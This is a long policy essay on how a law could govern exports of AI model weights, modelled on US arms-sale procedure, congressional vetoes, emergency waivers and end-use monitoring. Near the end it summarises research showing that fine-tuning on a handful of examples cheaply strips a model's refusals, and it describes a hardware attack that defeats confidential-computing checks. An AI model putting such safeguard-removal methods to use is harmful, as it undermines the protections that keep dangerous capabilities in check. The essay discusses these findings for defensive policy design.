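If the committees still object to an arms sale after reading the notice and questioning officials, their formal remedy is a joint resolution of disapproval, which the president can veto. Congress had a stronger remedy until 1983, and the reason it lost that remedy also limits what a law on model weights can do.

### The veto that Congress lost

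From 1974, a simple majority in each chamber could block a government-to-government sale by concurrent resolution, which the president could not veto. *Made in the U.S.A* (Giroti 2025), a note in the Georgetown Law Journal, treats this as the "core bargain" of the AECA, in which Congress let the president approve sales because it could reverse any particular decision by itself.

The Supreme Court ended the bargain in an immigration case, *INS v. Chadha*. Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya, had overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain. A statute let either chamber of Congress reverse such decisions, and in 1975 the House reversed this one. Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that the House had legislated, because its vote changed Chadha's legal rights. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both chambers and go to the president, and the House's vote met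 neither requirement.

The AECA's veto required both chambers to act, so it passed half of this test, but it still bypassed the president. Justice Byron White warned in dissent that the ruling would end nearly 200 other statutory provisions. Congress repaired the AECA in February 1986 with a short law that Mortsolf calls "unheralded, yet highly significant". U.S. Congress' *Public Law 99-247* (1986) replaced "adopts a concurrent resolution" with "enacts a joint resolution". After that change, a resolution blocking a transfer the president had proposed had to go to the president for signature.

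If a weights law revived the legislative veto by letting a committee, or even both chambers, cancel a Commerce licence without the president's signature, a court would almost certainly strike that clause down. Holds work only because the executive chooses to respect them. Drafters therefore have two lawful designs. A transfer can go ahead unless Congress passes a law to stop it, as arms sales do now, or it can be illegal until Congress passes a law to permit it.

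### The arithmetic of a veto

Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. A president therefore needs the support of only either 34 senators or 146 representatives to complete a sale.

Opponents must first get a vote on a resolution of disapproval, which the AECA makes fairly easy in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Foreign Relations Committee has ten calendar days to report on the resolution, or five days for government-to-government sales to close allies. After that, any senator who supports the resolution can move to take it from the committee, and the rules allow only an hour of debate on the motion.

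The AECA has no five-day rule for commercial sales. A senator who objects to a commercial sale to an ally and introduces a resolution on the first day of the 15-day review must therefore wait until the tenth day to force a vote. Weights transfers would mostly resemble commercial sales, so a law that copied those provisions would have the same problem.

The House has no such procedure. The majority on the Foreign Affairs Committee can ignore a resolution, so a president whose party controls the House may never have to veto one.

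### When objections changed a sale

Congress has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution of disapproval. It has come close, and some of its failed attempts changed what the buyer received.

In 1981 President Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia missiles, refuelling aircraft and the E-3A, a radar aircraft that can track other planes from a great distance. Congress still had its old veto. The House voted 301 to 111 to block the sale, but the Senate rejected an identical resolution two weeks later, by 52 votes to 48, after Reagan made written commitments about the sale. In 1985 Congress passed a law requiring Reagan to certify, before delivering the radar aircraft, that those commitments had been met. Congress could still add this condition because the Saudis had not yet received the aircraft.

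Jordan fared worse in 1985. In October, Reagan notified Congress of a $1.9 billion sale of fighters, air defence missiles and armoured vehicles. The Senate voted 97-1 to delay it. The Los Angeles Times' *97-1 Senate Vote Blocks Arms Package for Jordan* reported that Reagan and Secretary of State George Shultz, busy with a Soviet summit, had not lobbied very hard. A veto would have been futile against a majority of that size. According to the Reagan Library (1985), Reagan signed the measure on 25 November. It barred any contract for the advanced weapons before 1 March 1986 unless Jordan began direct talks with Israel. As that date approached, the administration faced what the Los Angeles Times' *Administration Puts Off Arms Sale to Jordan* called "certain defeat" and postponed the sale indefinitely.

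According to Roll Call's *Sanders’ effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026), the Jordan measure is the only one of 127 joint resolutions of disapproval to become law. It only delayed the sale by about three months, which is why people can still say that Congress has never blocked a sale this way. Still, Jordan did not get the weapons as planned, and Congress achieved that through ordinary legislation.

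The new disapproval procedure had its first serious test two months after it became law. In April 1986 Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia 1,700 Sidewinder missiles, 100 Harpoon missiles, and 200 launchers and 600 reloads for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The Senate voted 73 to 22 to block the sale, and the House voted 356 to 62. Under the rule that *Chadha* ended, those two votes would have stopped the sale.

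Reagan vetoed the resolution on 21 May and on the same day promised the Senate majority leader, Robert Dole, that he would drop the Stingers from the sale. On 5 June the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override, one vote short, and the sale of the other missiles went ahead. It is unclear whether dropping the Stingers won over the last few senators, but the timing suggests Reagan thought it might.

Pakistan lost a purchase of eight F-16 fighters in 2016, even though opponents failed that March to force a vote on a resolution against the sale. Members of Congress objected to Pakistan's using American military aid to pay for the jets, so the State Department told Pakistan to use its own money. Pakistan had not signed the offer when it expired in May.

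The Congressional Research Service concludes from cases like these that congressional opposition has affected the timing and contents of some sales, and may have dissuaded presidents from proposing others. Such deterrence is likely but almost impossible to count, since a sale that officials abandon may leave no public record. Most of the documented concessions are old. In 1985 and 1986 many senators from Reagan's party opposed the sales, so an override was a realistic threat. The Pakistani case depended on American money, which a wealthy buyer of model weights would not need.

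### The vetoes of 2019

The 2019 contest is a better guide to what happens when a president refuses to bargain. On 24 May, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited an emergency over Iran to push through the 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan.

The Senate passed resolutions against all 22 transfers on 20 June, approving the first two by 53 votes to 45. The House passed three of the resolutions on 17 July. President Trump vetoed all three a week later. On 29 July the Senate failed to override any of the vetoes, with no attempt getting more than 46 votes.

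Majorities in both chambers, including some Republicans, had opposed the sales, but Trump made no obvious concession like the one over the Stingers. The difference was probably the size of the majority. Trump could see from the first Senate vote that his opponents were 14 short of the 67 votes they might need to override a veto.

One of the vetoed resolutions concerned an agreement to make parts for Paveway guided bombs in Saudi Arabia. Manufacturing deals of this kind most resemble a weights transfer, because Saudi engineers would keep what they had learned even if a later Congress stopped further shipments of bombs.

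### Disapproval votes since 2024

Most of the recent votes have concerned sales to Israel. Senator Bernie Sanders tried to block five sales in 2024, and none of his resolutions received more than 19 votes. By July 2025, 27 Democrats were voting to block sales, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Senate again fails to block weapons to Israel*, although Roll Call puts the figure at 23. On 15 April 2026 the Senate voted 40 to 59 on blocking a $295 million sale of bulldozers and 36 to 63 on blocking a $151.8 million sale of 12,000 bombs.

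Democrats have also objected to sales to the Gulf. In June 2025 the Senate rejected motions by Senator Chris Murphy against sales to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, each by 39 votes to 56, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery (2025).

Support for blocking sales to Israel therefore roughly doubled in under two years, but almost all of the growth came from Democrats. Seven Democrats joined every Republican who took part in voting to allow the bulldozer sale, Al-Monitor (2026) reported. Even with those seven votes, Sanders would have been 20 short of overriding a veto. The votes may influence a future president or Israel's own expectations, but they posed little threat to the sales.

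A motion on human rights reporting has come closer to passing. Section 502B(c) of the Foreign Assistance Act lets either chamber demand a report on a country's human rights practices, and security assistance to that country stops if the State Department does not deliver the report within 30 days. On 29 September 2026 the Senate voted 51 to 47 against taking up such a request about Israel, according to the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 119th Congress* (2026). Some senators are evidently more willing to request information about an ally than to refuse it weapons.

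A weights law could likewise let one chamber demand specific information, with the transfer paused until Commerce supplied it. A court might see this as a disguised form of the one-chamber veto struck down in *Chadha*. The drafter's best answer would be that Commerce could end the pause at any time by supplying the information.

### Emergency waivers

A president who uses the AECA's emergency waiver must give Congress a detailed justification, including a description of the emergency. The statute does not define "emergency", and Giroti says courts do not review the president's reasons.

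Presidents once used this power rarely. Giroti counts three occasions before 2019, in 1979, 1984 and 1990, though the Congressional Research Service's list of earlier recipients suggests there were a few more. Since then it has become fairly common:

| Date | Buyers | What the waivers covered |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan | 22 transfers worth about $8.1 billion |
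| April 2022 | Ukraine | Ammunition |
| December 2023 | Israel | Tank and artillery rounds |
| April and May 2024 | Ukraine | Support for air defence missiles, and three rocket launchers |
| February 2025 | Israel | Bombs, guidance kits and bulldozers |
| March 2026 | Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Jordan and Kuwait | Bombs, missiles, radars and aircraft support worth at least $17 billion |
| May 2026 | Bahrain, Israel, Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates | Air defence interceptors and other weapons worth $25.8 billion |

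The waivers of March and May 2026, issued around the US war with Iran, covered about $43 billion of weapons, more than five times the value of the 2019 package. This total may be too low, because its March figure comes from Responsible Statecraft's *Emergency waivers move arms for Israel, UAE to speed lane*, which put the sales to the three Arab buyers at $16.5 billion or more. *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks Calls out Trump Admin* (2026), from Rep. Gregory Meeks's office, put them at over $20 billion.

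The public also learned about the May sales in stages. Breaking Defense's *US clears $8.6 billion arms sales to Middle East countries* (2026) gave the value the administration first announced. Six days after Secretary of State Marco Rubio approved the sales, Bloomberg Government's *Rubio Approves $25.8 Billion in Weapons Push for Mideast Nations* (2026) reported a total three times as large. Lawmakers had received notice, but outsiders who wanted to object would have started with too low a figure.

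Some of these emergencies were real. Ukraine was fighting an invasion, and delaying its ammunition for a month while senators reviewed the sale would have made little sense. The waivers are harder to defend when the weapons do not exist yet. One notice in the February 2025 package covered about $676 million of munitions for Israel, with deliveries estimated to begin in 2028, even though the review period for Israel is only 15 days. According to most of the March 2026 announcements, manufacturers also still had to make the weapons, although some bombs for Israel came from existing stocks.

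A two-week wait rarely changes a delivery date three years away, though the administration could reasonably answer that an earlier contract gets the buyer an earlier place in the production queue and that a quick approval reassures a partner under attack. Elias Yousif of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Responsible Statecraft that the waivers seemed to be "about avoiding scrutiny".

The duty to justify a waiver has not restrained presidents much either. Giroti notes that the 2019 package included a transfer of bombs from the United Arab Emirates to Jordan and several manufacturing agreements that would take years to produce anything. According to the Arms Control Association (2025), Rubio did not name a specific emergency when he announced the 2025 waiver. He may have told Congress more in private, but even then Congress's only quick way to reject his explanation was the same joint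 resolution that the president could veto.

Congress can still vote after a waiver, but the vote may come late. In April 2026 the Senate voted on some of the bombs that Rubio had released in March. By then the administration was free to sign the contract, so a successful resolution would have meant breaking a deal with an ally in the middle of a war.

Section 614 of the Foreign Assistance Act contains a tighter waiver. It lets the president set aside the AECA's rules for sales that are "vital" to American security, but caps these sales at $750 million a year, with no more than $500 million for one country. The president must consult four committees and give them a written justification beforehand. The cap is useful because it discourages presidents from using the waiver for doubtful emergencies, which could leave too little of the allowance for a real one later in the year.

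### Exemptions for Australia and the United Kingdom

Congress can also permanently give up its review of transfers to a group of buyers. It has done this in part for Australia and the United Kingdom, America's partners in the AUKUS defence pact. In December 2023 it authorised the State Department to let approved users in the three countries trade many defence items without licences, and the exemption took effect in September 2024. Congress continued to receive notices of this trade until the 2025 law ended them. The US government must still notify Congress of its own sales to both countries.

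The AUKUS exemption applies only to approved users, so being based in Britain is not enough, and it excludes a list of especially sensitive technologies. A weights law could borrow both features by exempting ordinary updates to approved sites in close allies from notice, while listing abilities, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws, that always require it. Drafters should expect pressure to widen whatever exemption they write. For AUKUS, Congress removed the licence requirement first and the notice requirement about two years later.

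### Requiring approval instead

The alternative to letting Congress disapprove a sale is to forbid the sale until Congress approves it. This is lawful under *Chadha* because an approval passes both chambers and goes to the president like any other bill. Congress already has to approve some civil nuclear agreements this way.

Joe Biden, then a senator, proposed the rule for arms sales in 1986, but only for sales that were controversial because of their size and buyer. Two bills revived it in 2021, the National Security Powers Act in the Senate and the National Security Reforms and Accountability Act in the House, but neither became law. They would have required a vote on certain large sales to countries other than NATO members and a short list of close partners. The House bill covered air-to-ground munitions, tanks, armoured vehicles, aircraft and related training, in sales worth more than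 $14 million.

Giroti supports the idea and describes it as lowering the number of votes Congress needs from 67 to 51 in the Senate and from 290 to 218 in the House. This slightly understates the change. Supporters of a sale would need those 51 and 218 votes, but opponents would not need a majority in both chambers, because the sale would fail if either chamber rejected it or did nothing.

The past contests show how much the rule matters. If members had voted the same way under each system, the results would have been:

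| Sale | Old veto, by concurrent resolution | Current rule, by joint resolution | Approval requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar aircraft for Saudi Arabia, 1981 | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Missiles for Saudi Arabia, 1986 | Refused | Allowed, without Stingers | Refused |
| Bomb parts made in Saudi Arabia, 2019 | Refused | Allowed | Refused |
| Bombs for Israel, 2026 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, if the House agreed |

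In practice, some of the refused sales would probably have gone through in a different form. Reagan, for example, would have had a reason to drop the Stingers before the first vote instead of after the veto. The last row is partly hypothetical, since the 2021 bills would probably have exempted Israel as a close partner, but it does show that an approval requirement is a weak check on a president whose party controls Congress and supports the sale.

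Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi's No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act, introduced in August 2025, would bar exports of advanced AI chips to China unless the Commerce Department approved a shipment after a security review and Congress then passed a joint resolution approving that specific shipment. According to Congress.wiki, the law would have a few exceptions, such as chips for American embassies and chips returning after repair, and would expire after three years.

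Congress is unlikely to pass a separate law for each shipment of chips, so the bill would work mostly as a ban, which may be what its supporters want. Requiring a law for each transfer would be more practical for weights, because a buyer needs only one copy and can make more itself.

### The case against an approval requirement

Congress is slow, and opponents of requiring its approval worry that routine sales would fill its calendar or that it would fail to respond to a war. A coalition of civil society groups estimated that Murphy's Senate bill would require only about 60 votes a year, many of which Congress could combine. Supporters also point out that Congress approved weapons for Ukraine quickly after the 2022 invasion. But when President Biden asked for another large aid package in October 2023, Congress did not pass it until April 2024.

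More seriously, nobody has to take responsibility for a refusal. A committee chair could stop a transfer by not scheduling a vote on it, perhaps because of an unrelated dispute with the developer or the president. Giroti replies that failure to agree may indicate that a sale is too controversial, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". That is fair when members have debated the sale and disagreed, but less convincing when they have not considered it. The company would also struggle to appeal, because there would be no vote to challenge.

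The law can reduce this problem by requiring both chambers to vote within 30 days of the formal notice. It could also bar amendments and the filibuster, which would otherwise let 41 senators block the approval. A chamber could still avoid the vote, since each controls its own rules, but its members would have to vote to do so. In March 2025, for instance, the House avoided a vote on Trump's tariffs by declaring that the remaining days of its session did not count as calendar days.

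Presidents also value the freedom to make promises. A president who offers an ally a model during a negotiation would have to warn that Congress might block the transfer, and other governments may prefer a supplier whose leader can agree without legislative approval. Defenders of executive power add that arms sales require secrecy and a consistent foreign policy, which a Congress of 535 members is unlikely to provide. But the United States already negotiates treaties and trade agreements under the same constraint, and allies have reason to value congressional support because it makes a promise more likely to survive the next election.

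AI raises a further worry because the sellers are a handful of well-known companies. Members voting on a fighter jet sale mostly think about the buyer, but with a model they might consider whether its developer had antagonised their party. Anthropic's disputes with the administration in 2026 make this easy to imagine. An approval requirement would not remove favouritism from the executive, and it could introduce favouritism in the legislature as well. The best protection is probably to fix the resolution's wording in advance, so that members can accept or reject the transfer but cannot attach demands about the company's other products.

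### The rule for a transfer that nobody can undo

These objections are strong enough to rule out requiring Congress to approve every transfer of model weights, including those of unremarkable models. For the most dangerous transfers, though, requiring an act of Congress is the better rule.

Under the disapproval system, there is a high risk that Congress will act too late. That risk is tolerable for arms because Congress can still add conditions before delivery, as it did with the radar aircraft. If opponents of a weights transfer need several weeks to assemble two thirds of both chambers, the transfer will usually have happened before they can block it.

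Wrongly allowing a transfer is also harder to reverse than wrongly refusing one, because the recipient keeps the copy. Congress can approve a refused transfer the next month, and in the meantime the buyer can often use the model through hosted access. Refusal can still do harm, since an ally might suffer an attack that the model would have helped it prevent, or might turn to a Chinese open-weight model and stay with it. These harms are mostly temporary, and they shrink as models of similar ability become freely available.

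The level of review could reasonably follow the test for notification. If a model has a dangerous ability that the best published model lacks, and the recipient is outside the list of close allies or its site fails the security standard, Congress should have to approve the transfer. If the same model is going to a close ally's secure site, it would be enough to notify Congress and give it the chance to disapprove. If a model has no such ability, Commerce could license it without involving Congress. Few transfers would need a vote, particularly if one resolution could approve a class of models for a year.

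This would not stop a president with willing majorities in both chambers, but it would force those majorities to go on record approving the transfer before the copy left. The 2019 and 2026 waivers did not require anyone in Congress to do that.

### An emergency waiver for weights

A weights law would still need a waiver for emergencies in which a 30-day wait would be unreasonable. For example, an enemy might cut the undersea cables to an allied island and begin attacking its power grid. The island's engineers would need a model that can find and repair flaws in the grid's software, but they could not reach one over the network.

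The cut cables matter in this example because in most emergencies the developer could give the ally hosted access the same afternoon. The president should therefore have to explain why hosted access would not work. The president should also have to identify a threat more specific than "tensions in the region", explain how the model would help counter it, and state why the normal review would take too long.

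The justification should reach the committees before the copy leaves the country, along with any existing test results and site assessments. Classified delivery would take minutes, so secrecy would not justify a delay.

A delivery deadline would discourage waivers for transfers that are not urgent. If the recipient had not installed the model within, say, seven days, the waiver would lapse and the normal review would begin. This rule would be unfair to a missile manufacturer, which may need years to fill an order, but a developer can send files almost at once. A similar rule for arms would have prevented the use of an emergency waiver for munitions due in 2028.

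The 2021 House bill would have ended a declared emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it. That works for a power the president is still using, but ending an emergency does not remove a copy of the weights from a foreign computer. An emergency transfer should go only to machines that the US government or the developer controls, such as servers at an American base or embassy, and local engineers could use the model on those machines. If Congress did not approve the transfer within 30 days, the operators would have to delete the copy. Giving the weights to the foreign government itself should always require a vote in Congress.

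Finally, the law should limit the number of waivers, as section 614 limits their value. Two a year would probably be enough. A president who needed a third would have to ask Congress, which can act quickly when the emergency is obvious.

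## Keeping control after a transfer is approved

Buyers of American weapons often wait years for delivery. Until the weapons arrive, Congress can still stop a sale by ordinary legislation or add conditions, as it did in 1985 for Saudi Arabia's radar aircraft.

The executive can also hold weapons back. In May 2026 the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, told senators that the United States had paused deliveries to Taiwan to save munitions for its own war, according to Breaking Defense's *The US is delaying weapon sales to allies* (2026). American officials also reportedly warned Japan of serious delays to 400 Tomahawk missiles. Neither buyer had done anything wrong, but a seller can withhold missiles for any reason while it still has them.

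The seller keeps some influence after delivery because the buyer will need spare parts, munitions and upgrades. A determined buyer can manage without the seller's help for a long time. Iran received 79 F-14 fighters before its 1979 revolution and kept some of them flying for more than forty years with smuggled, salvaged and home-made parts. But much of the fleet could not fly, so the American cut-off of supplies did limit Iran's use of the aircraft.

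### What the AECA provides after approval

A government that buys arms from the US government must promise not to pass them on, or use them for anything but the agreed purposes, without the president's consent. It must also protect them about as well as the United States would. These terms come from section 3 of the AECA (*Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* in the U.S. Code). The president may consent to a retransfer only if the United States would supply the weapon to the new recipient directly. For expensive items, Congress gets the usual 15 or 30 days' notice and can pass a joint resolution against the retransfer.

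If a buyer substantially breaks these promises, the United States must stop selling to it and cancel or halt any deliveries already agreed to. The president can declare such a breach, as can Congress by joint resolution. After declaring a breach, the president can still allow cash sales and deliveries by certifying that stopping them would significantly harm American security, unless Congress has passed its own resolution declaring the breach.

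The executive must also report to Congress 45 days before it delivers an upgraded version of a weapon Congress has already reviewed. If the upgrade alone costs enough to meet the normal notification threshold, the executive must also send a new notice, which starts a new review. The Congressional Research Service notes that in February 2025 the Trump administration used this provision to add 10,000 artillery rounds, among other items, to a sale to Israel that the Biden administration had pushed through with an emergency waiver. Additional shells would not ordinarily be called an upgrade, so a law on model weights should define the word carefully.

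Section 36(i), which Congress added in 2014, lets a committee ask for notice at least 30 days before a shipment. A committee that had grown worried about a buyer since the sale could use it. But the chair and ranking member must ask jointly, so the minority cannot make the request alone, as it can when placing a hold. The text in the U.S. Code also covers only government-to-government sales, while most transfers of model weights would resemble commercial sales.

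### What auditors found about monitoring

Since 1996, the AECA has required the executive to monitor how buyers use American weapons. Under the Defense Department's Golden Sentry programme, officials at US embassies must observe at least one item, or group of items, in each country every quarter. For 19 types of sensitive equipment, including certain missiles and night vision devices, they must inspect every item once a year and assess the security of the building that houses it, according to GAO's *Excess Defense Articles* (2025).

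Follow-up on possible violations has been poor. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) reports that the Defense Department had recorded 158 of them by February 2025. For 76, the record did not show the status or findings of the State Department's investigation. The State Department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. For most of the others, it could not show that it had considered whether they needed to be reported. One official had not investigated a report that an adversary had obtained an American anti-tank missile, even though the record gave the missile's serial number.

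GAO looked more closely at 12 incidents. While investigations into them were open, US officials approved at least $46 billion in new sales to the 12 buyers involved. Some of those incidents may have been trivial, and the department agreed to all six of GAO's recommendations. But the main penalty for a breach is losing future sales, and that penalty is hard to apply if nobody finishes the investigation.

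War makes monitoring harder. By November 2024, the Pentagon had records for only 44% of the items in Israel that needed enhanced checks, down from 69% before the war in Gaza (Defense News, *Over $13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked*, 2025). The Pentagon's inspector general blamed short staffing as well as the fighting. More staff can help even in wartime. In Ukraine, early reviews found serious gaps, but later ones found marked improvement after the United States added staff and checks (The Intercept, 2025).

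The State Department checks commercial sales through a separate programme, Blue Lantern. Under a third of the cases it closed in fiscal year 2025 ended unfavourably, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*. Officials tend to pick cases that look suspicious, so the failure rate among all exports is probably much lower. Some checks take place before the department issues a licence, and only these would prevent a bad transfer of weights.

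Even a perfect inventory would not detect misuse, because counting the missiles still in storage does not show what the buyer hit with the ones it fired. GAO concluded in 2022 that the Pentagon had not designed Golden Sentry to detect whether buyers used weapons for authorised purposes, and the department had not carried out the resulting recommendation by December 2025.

### How long a model takes to move

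A model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) a second would move it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. Storing each weight in two bytes would double the time, and compressing the weights to half a byte would halve it. Someone without a fast connection could copy the file to a portable drive and take it home.

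Congress would therefore have about 13 minutes to pass a law between approval and delivery. A rule like section 36(i) would require notice 30 days before shipment, but because delivery takes only minutes, the notice period would in practice just lengthen the original review.

In its 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, BIS warned cloud companies that helping a foreign customer train a controlled model created a substantial risk of export because of the weights' "digital nature". It told them to ask about the customer's plans before the model existed.

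The government could still punish the recipient after the transfer, for example by refusing to approve future models. But to limit what the recipient does with the copy it already has, the developer or the government needs a means of control comparable to withholding undelivered missiles or spare parts after an arms sale.

### Keeping the weights on the developer's machines

The simplest substitute is for the developer to run the model on its own computers in the buyer's country. The buyer gets fast access but never holds the weights. The developer keeps an off switch like the one Anthropic used in June 2026, which it would not have for a copy on a foreign ministry's servers.

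The risks of seizure and theft by staff remain, but developers can slow a theft over the network by limiting how fast data leaves the building. Anthropic announced controls of this kind in May 2025, reasoning that a model's large size makes it easier to protect. At 10 megabits a second, the terabyte in the example would take more than nine days to transfer, which gives a security team time to notice. The limit does not stop someone from physically removing a drive.

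A customer with hosted access can still use the model's answers to distil some of its abilities into another model. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that in September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, accused Chinese companies of systematically doing this to American models. Hosted access has this weakness wherever the weights are kept, so keeping them in Virginia would not remove it.

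### Encrypted hardware

Some buyers insist on hosting the model in their own building, often because they run classified networks. Confidential computing, a set of security features in recent processors and AI chips, may let them do so without being able to read the weights.

The developer sends the weights in encrypted form. Before the model can run, the buyer's server produces a signed report on its chips and software. The developer's computers check the report and release the decryption key only if the chips and software match what the two sides agreed. The server then decrypts the weights inside a protected area that even its administrator cannot open.

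Companies already sell products of this kind. In 2025 Google began offering its Gemini models on servers in customers' own buildings, including servers cut off from the internet. The servers use Nvidia chips, and Nvidia said its confidential computing would protect the model from the customer and the customer's data from outsiders.

The protection is weakest against an owner who is willing to open the machine. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment that cost less than $1,000. They put a device between a server's processor and its memory, recovered the secret keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports, and showed that an attacker could use those keys to defeat the checks on Nvidia's AI chips as well. On AMD processors, they recovered a different kind of secret key from encryption software running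 inside the protected area. Intel and AMD do not promise protection against this kind of physical attack. A foreign intelligence service that has the server can attempt such an attack without having to hurry.

This makes encrypted hardware a reasonable safeguard when the recipient is a bank or a friendly ministry, but a poor one when it is a government that badly wants the weights. Tamper-detecting cases, cameras and American guards would all help, but each would also make the arrangement more like the developer's own data centre.

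If the recipient does not break in, the keys could provide continuing control, as spare parts do for fighter jets. If the keys expired every 90 days, the developer would have to renew them, and Congress could act on a late objection by passing a law forbidding the next renewal. Buyers have good reason to resist this, since a defence ministry does not want a vote in Washington to shut down its cyber defences, least of all during a war. The parties could agree on a longer period for close allies, but someone would still have to bring new keys to an isolated network in person.

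### Contracts and inspections

A contract can forbid the recipient to copy the weights, fine-tune them or let others use them, but it can do little once someone has broken it. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers under a licence for non-commercial use, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Two senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta in June to ask how this had happened, but by then it was too late to contain the leak.

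In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's early customers leaked a model that the French company had shared privately. Mistral had marked the copy so that the company could recognise it. Such marks may help a developer trace a leak to a customer, and fear of being traced probably makes customers more careful.

Courts can award damages but cannot bring the weights back. Damages are especially hard to collect from foreign governments, because American law allows lawsuits against them over commercial dealings but shields much of their property, including military property, from seizure. The U.S. government's better remedy is the one in section 3 of the AECA, stopping future transfers, but the GAO audit suggests that officials may be reluctant to use it against a valued customer.

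Inspections would face a problem that Golden Sentry does not, because a buyer can give away a copy of a model and still have the original. An official who checks serial numbers will notice a missing missile, but an inventory of models would still be correct after a copy was given away. Inspectors can confirm that the approved copy has the right digital fingerprint, that the seals on the server are intact and that only approved staff have logged in. They cannot confirm that no other copy exists, which also makes a recipient's promise to delete the weights almost impossible to verify.

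Inspectors might look for the computers needed to run a hidden copy. This could reveal a copy serving millions of users, but not one used by a small team of hackers. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, just enough to hold a trillion-weight model stored at one byte per weight. A country with a few thousand AI chips could easily set aside enough for one such server.

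### Dependence on updates

Weights do not wear out, so a recipient that loses the developer's support can keep using its copy indefinitely, but it will not get the next version. As long as American models are well ahead of the alternatives, the prospect of getting that version is probably the best reason for a recipient government to keep its promises, and this incentive does not depend on inspectors.

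This leverage is weaker when the recipient has good alternatives. If a published Chinese model is about six months behind, as Kimi K3 was in July 2026, an ally that loses access to American updates can soon replace its old copy with something better. The threat is also weak against a recipient that needs the model only once, such as an intelligence service that has already used it to find a hundred unknown flaws in a rival's software.

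Developers can make buyers more dependent on them by providing continuing support, such as engineers, fresh data and repairs to the software around the model. Buyers' own engineers can learn to do much of this work, so developers' influence may not last as long as a fighter jet manufacturer's.

### Protecting the copies from theft

A recipient who keeps every promise may still lose the weights to a thief. The usual way of describing protection against this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of security by the attacker each should stop:

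| Level | Should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The RAND team thought level 5 was not yet achievable and that developers would need help from national security agencies to reach it. Its advice included keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them. Any transfer abroad goes against that advice. If ten sites each had a 2% chance of losing the weights in a year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one site losing them that year would be about 18%.

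American laboratories do not seem to have reached level 4 themselves. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that security reviews cited by the *Financial Times* in December 2026 put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. The ratings come from two unnamed people, so they are not conclusive, but the companies' size and money evidently do not guarantee protection against a state.

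The AECA's security standard could be too weak if a law applied it to model weights. The standard requires a buyer to protect weapons as well as the US military does, which is demanding for missiles. The equivalent rule for weights would require a foreign site to protect them as well as their developer does. That could mean only security level 3, which a skilled foreign intelligence agency can defeat. The law should instead require a specific level, probably level 4 for any model with a listed dangerous ability.

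Developers could fairly object that requiring level 4 security in Warsaw makes little sense while Chinese hackers can steal the same file from San Francisco. The best answer is to require it in both places. Until Congress does that, reviewing foreign sites still has some value, because a thief needs only one copy and will look for the least protected one. But legislators should not assume that refusing a transfer prevents an adversary from getting the model.

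The law should also require the recipient to report a suspected theft to the developer within a day or two, and the developer to tell Commerce and the committees at once. The AECA already requires the president to report unauthorised transfers "immediately", but the State Department has rarely reported violations, so it would be wise to put the duty on the company too.

### When a change needs a new notice

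The Arms Export Control Act's rule on upgrades is designed for upgrades that the seller makes, but a recipient of model weights can make many upgrades itself. The most sensible test for an upgrade is whether it lets the recipient do something it could not have done with what it already had.

A new version from the developer should require a new notice if it has a listed ability that the reviewed version lacked, or scores much higher on one they share. The AECA's cost test for upgrades would not work here. A test based on computing power would also fail, because fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour in important ways with very little computation. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10^19 operations, less than a millionth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold.

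The AECA's 45-day wait would also take up about half of the average 86-day gap between Anthropic's versions in 2025. It would be better to apply the wait only to upgrades that meet the test and let the developer report the others on delivery.

A recipient that fine-tunes its own copy of a model sends nothing across a border, so there is no export to review. This is another reason to test the model without its refusals before the transfer, since fine-tuning can remove them cheaply. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues broke down the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

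Some safeguards are harder to remove. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues filtered documents about dangerous biology out of a model's training data. The model then resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, although it could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. A later update from the developer that adds the missing knowledge should count as an upgrade. Removing the refusals from a model locked inside encrypted hardware should also count, because the recipient could not have removed them itself.

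A model's abilities can also improve without any change to its weights. Better software for planning tasks and using hacking tools may turn a model that is mediocre at cyberattacks into a good one, while the digital fingerprint of its weights stays the same. A developer that supplies such software should evaluate the model and software together and give notice if the result meets the test.

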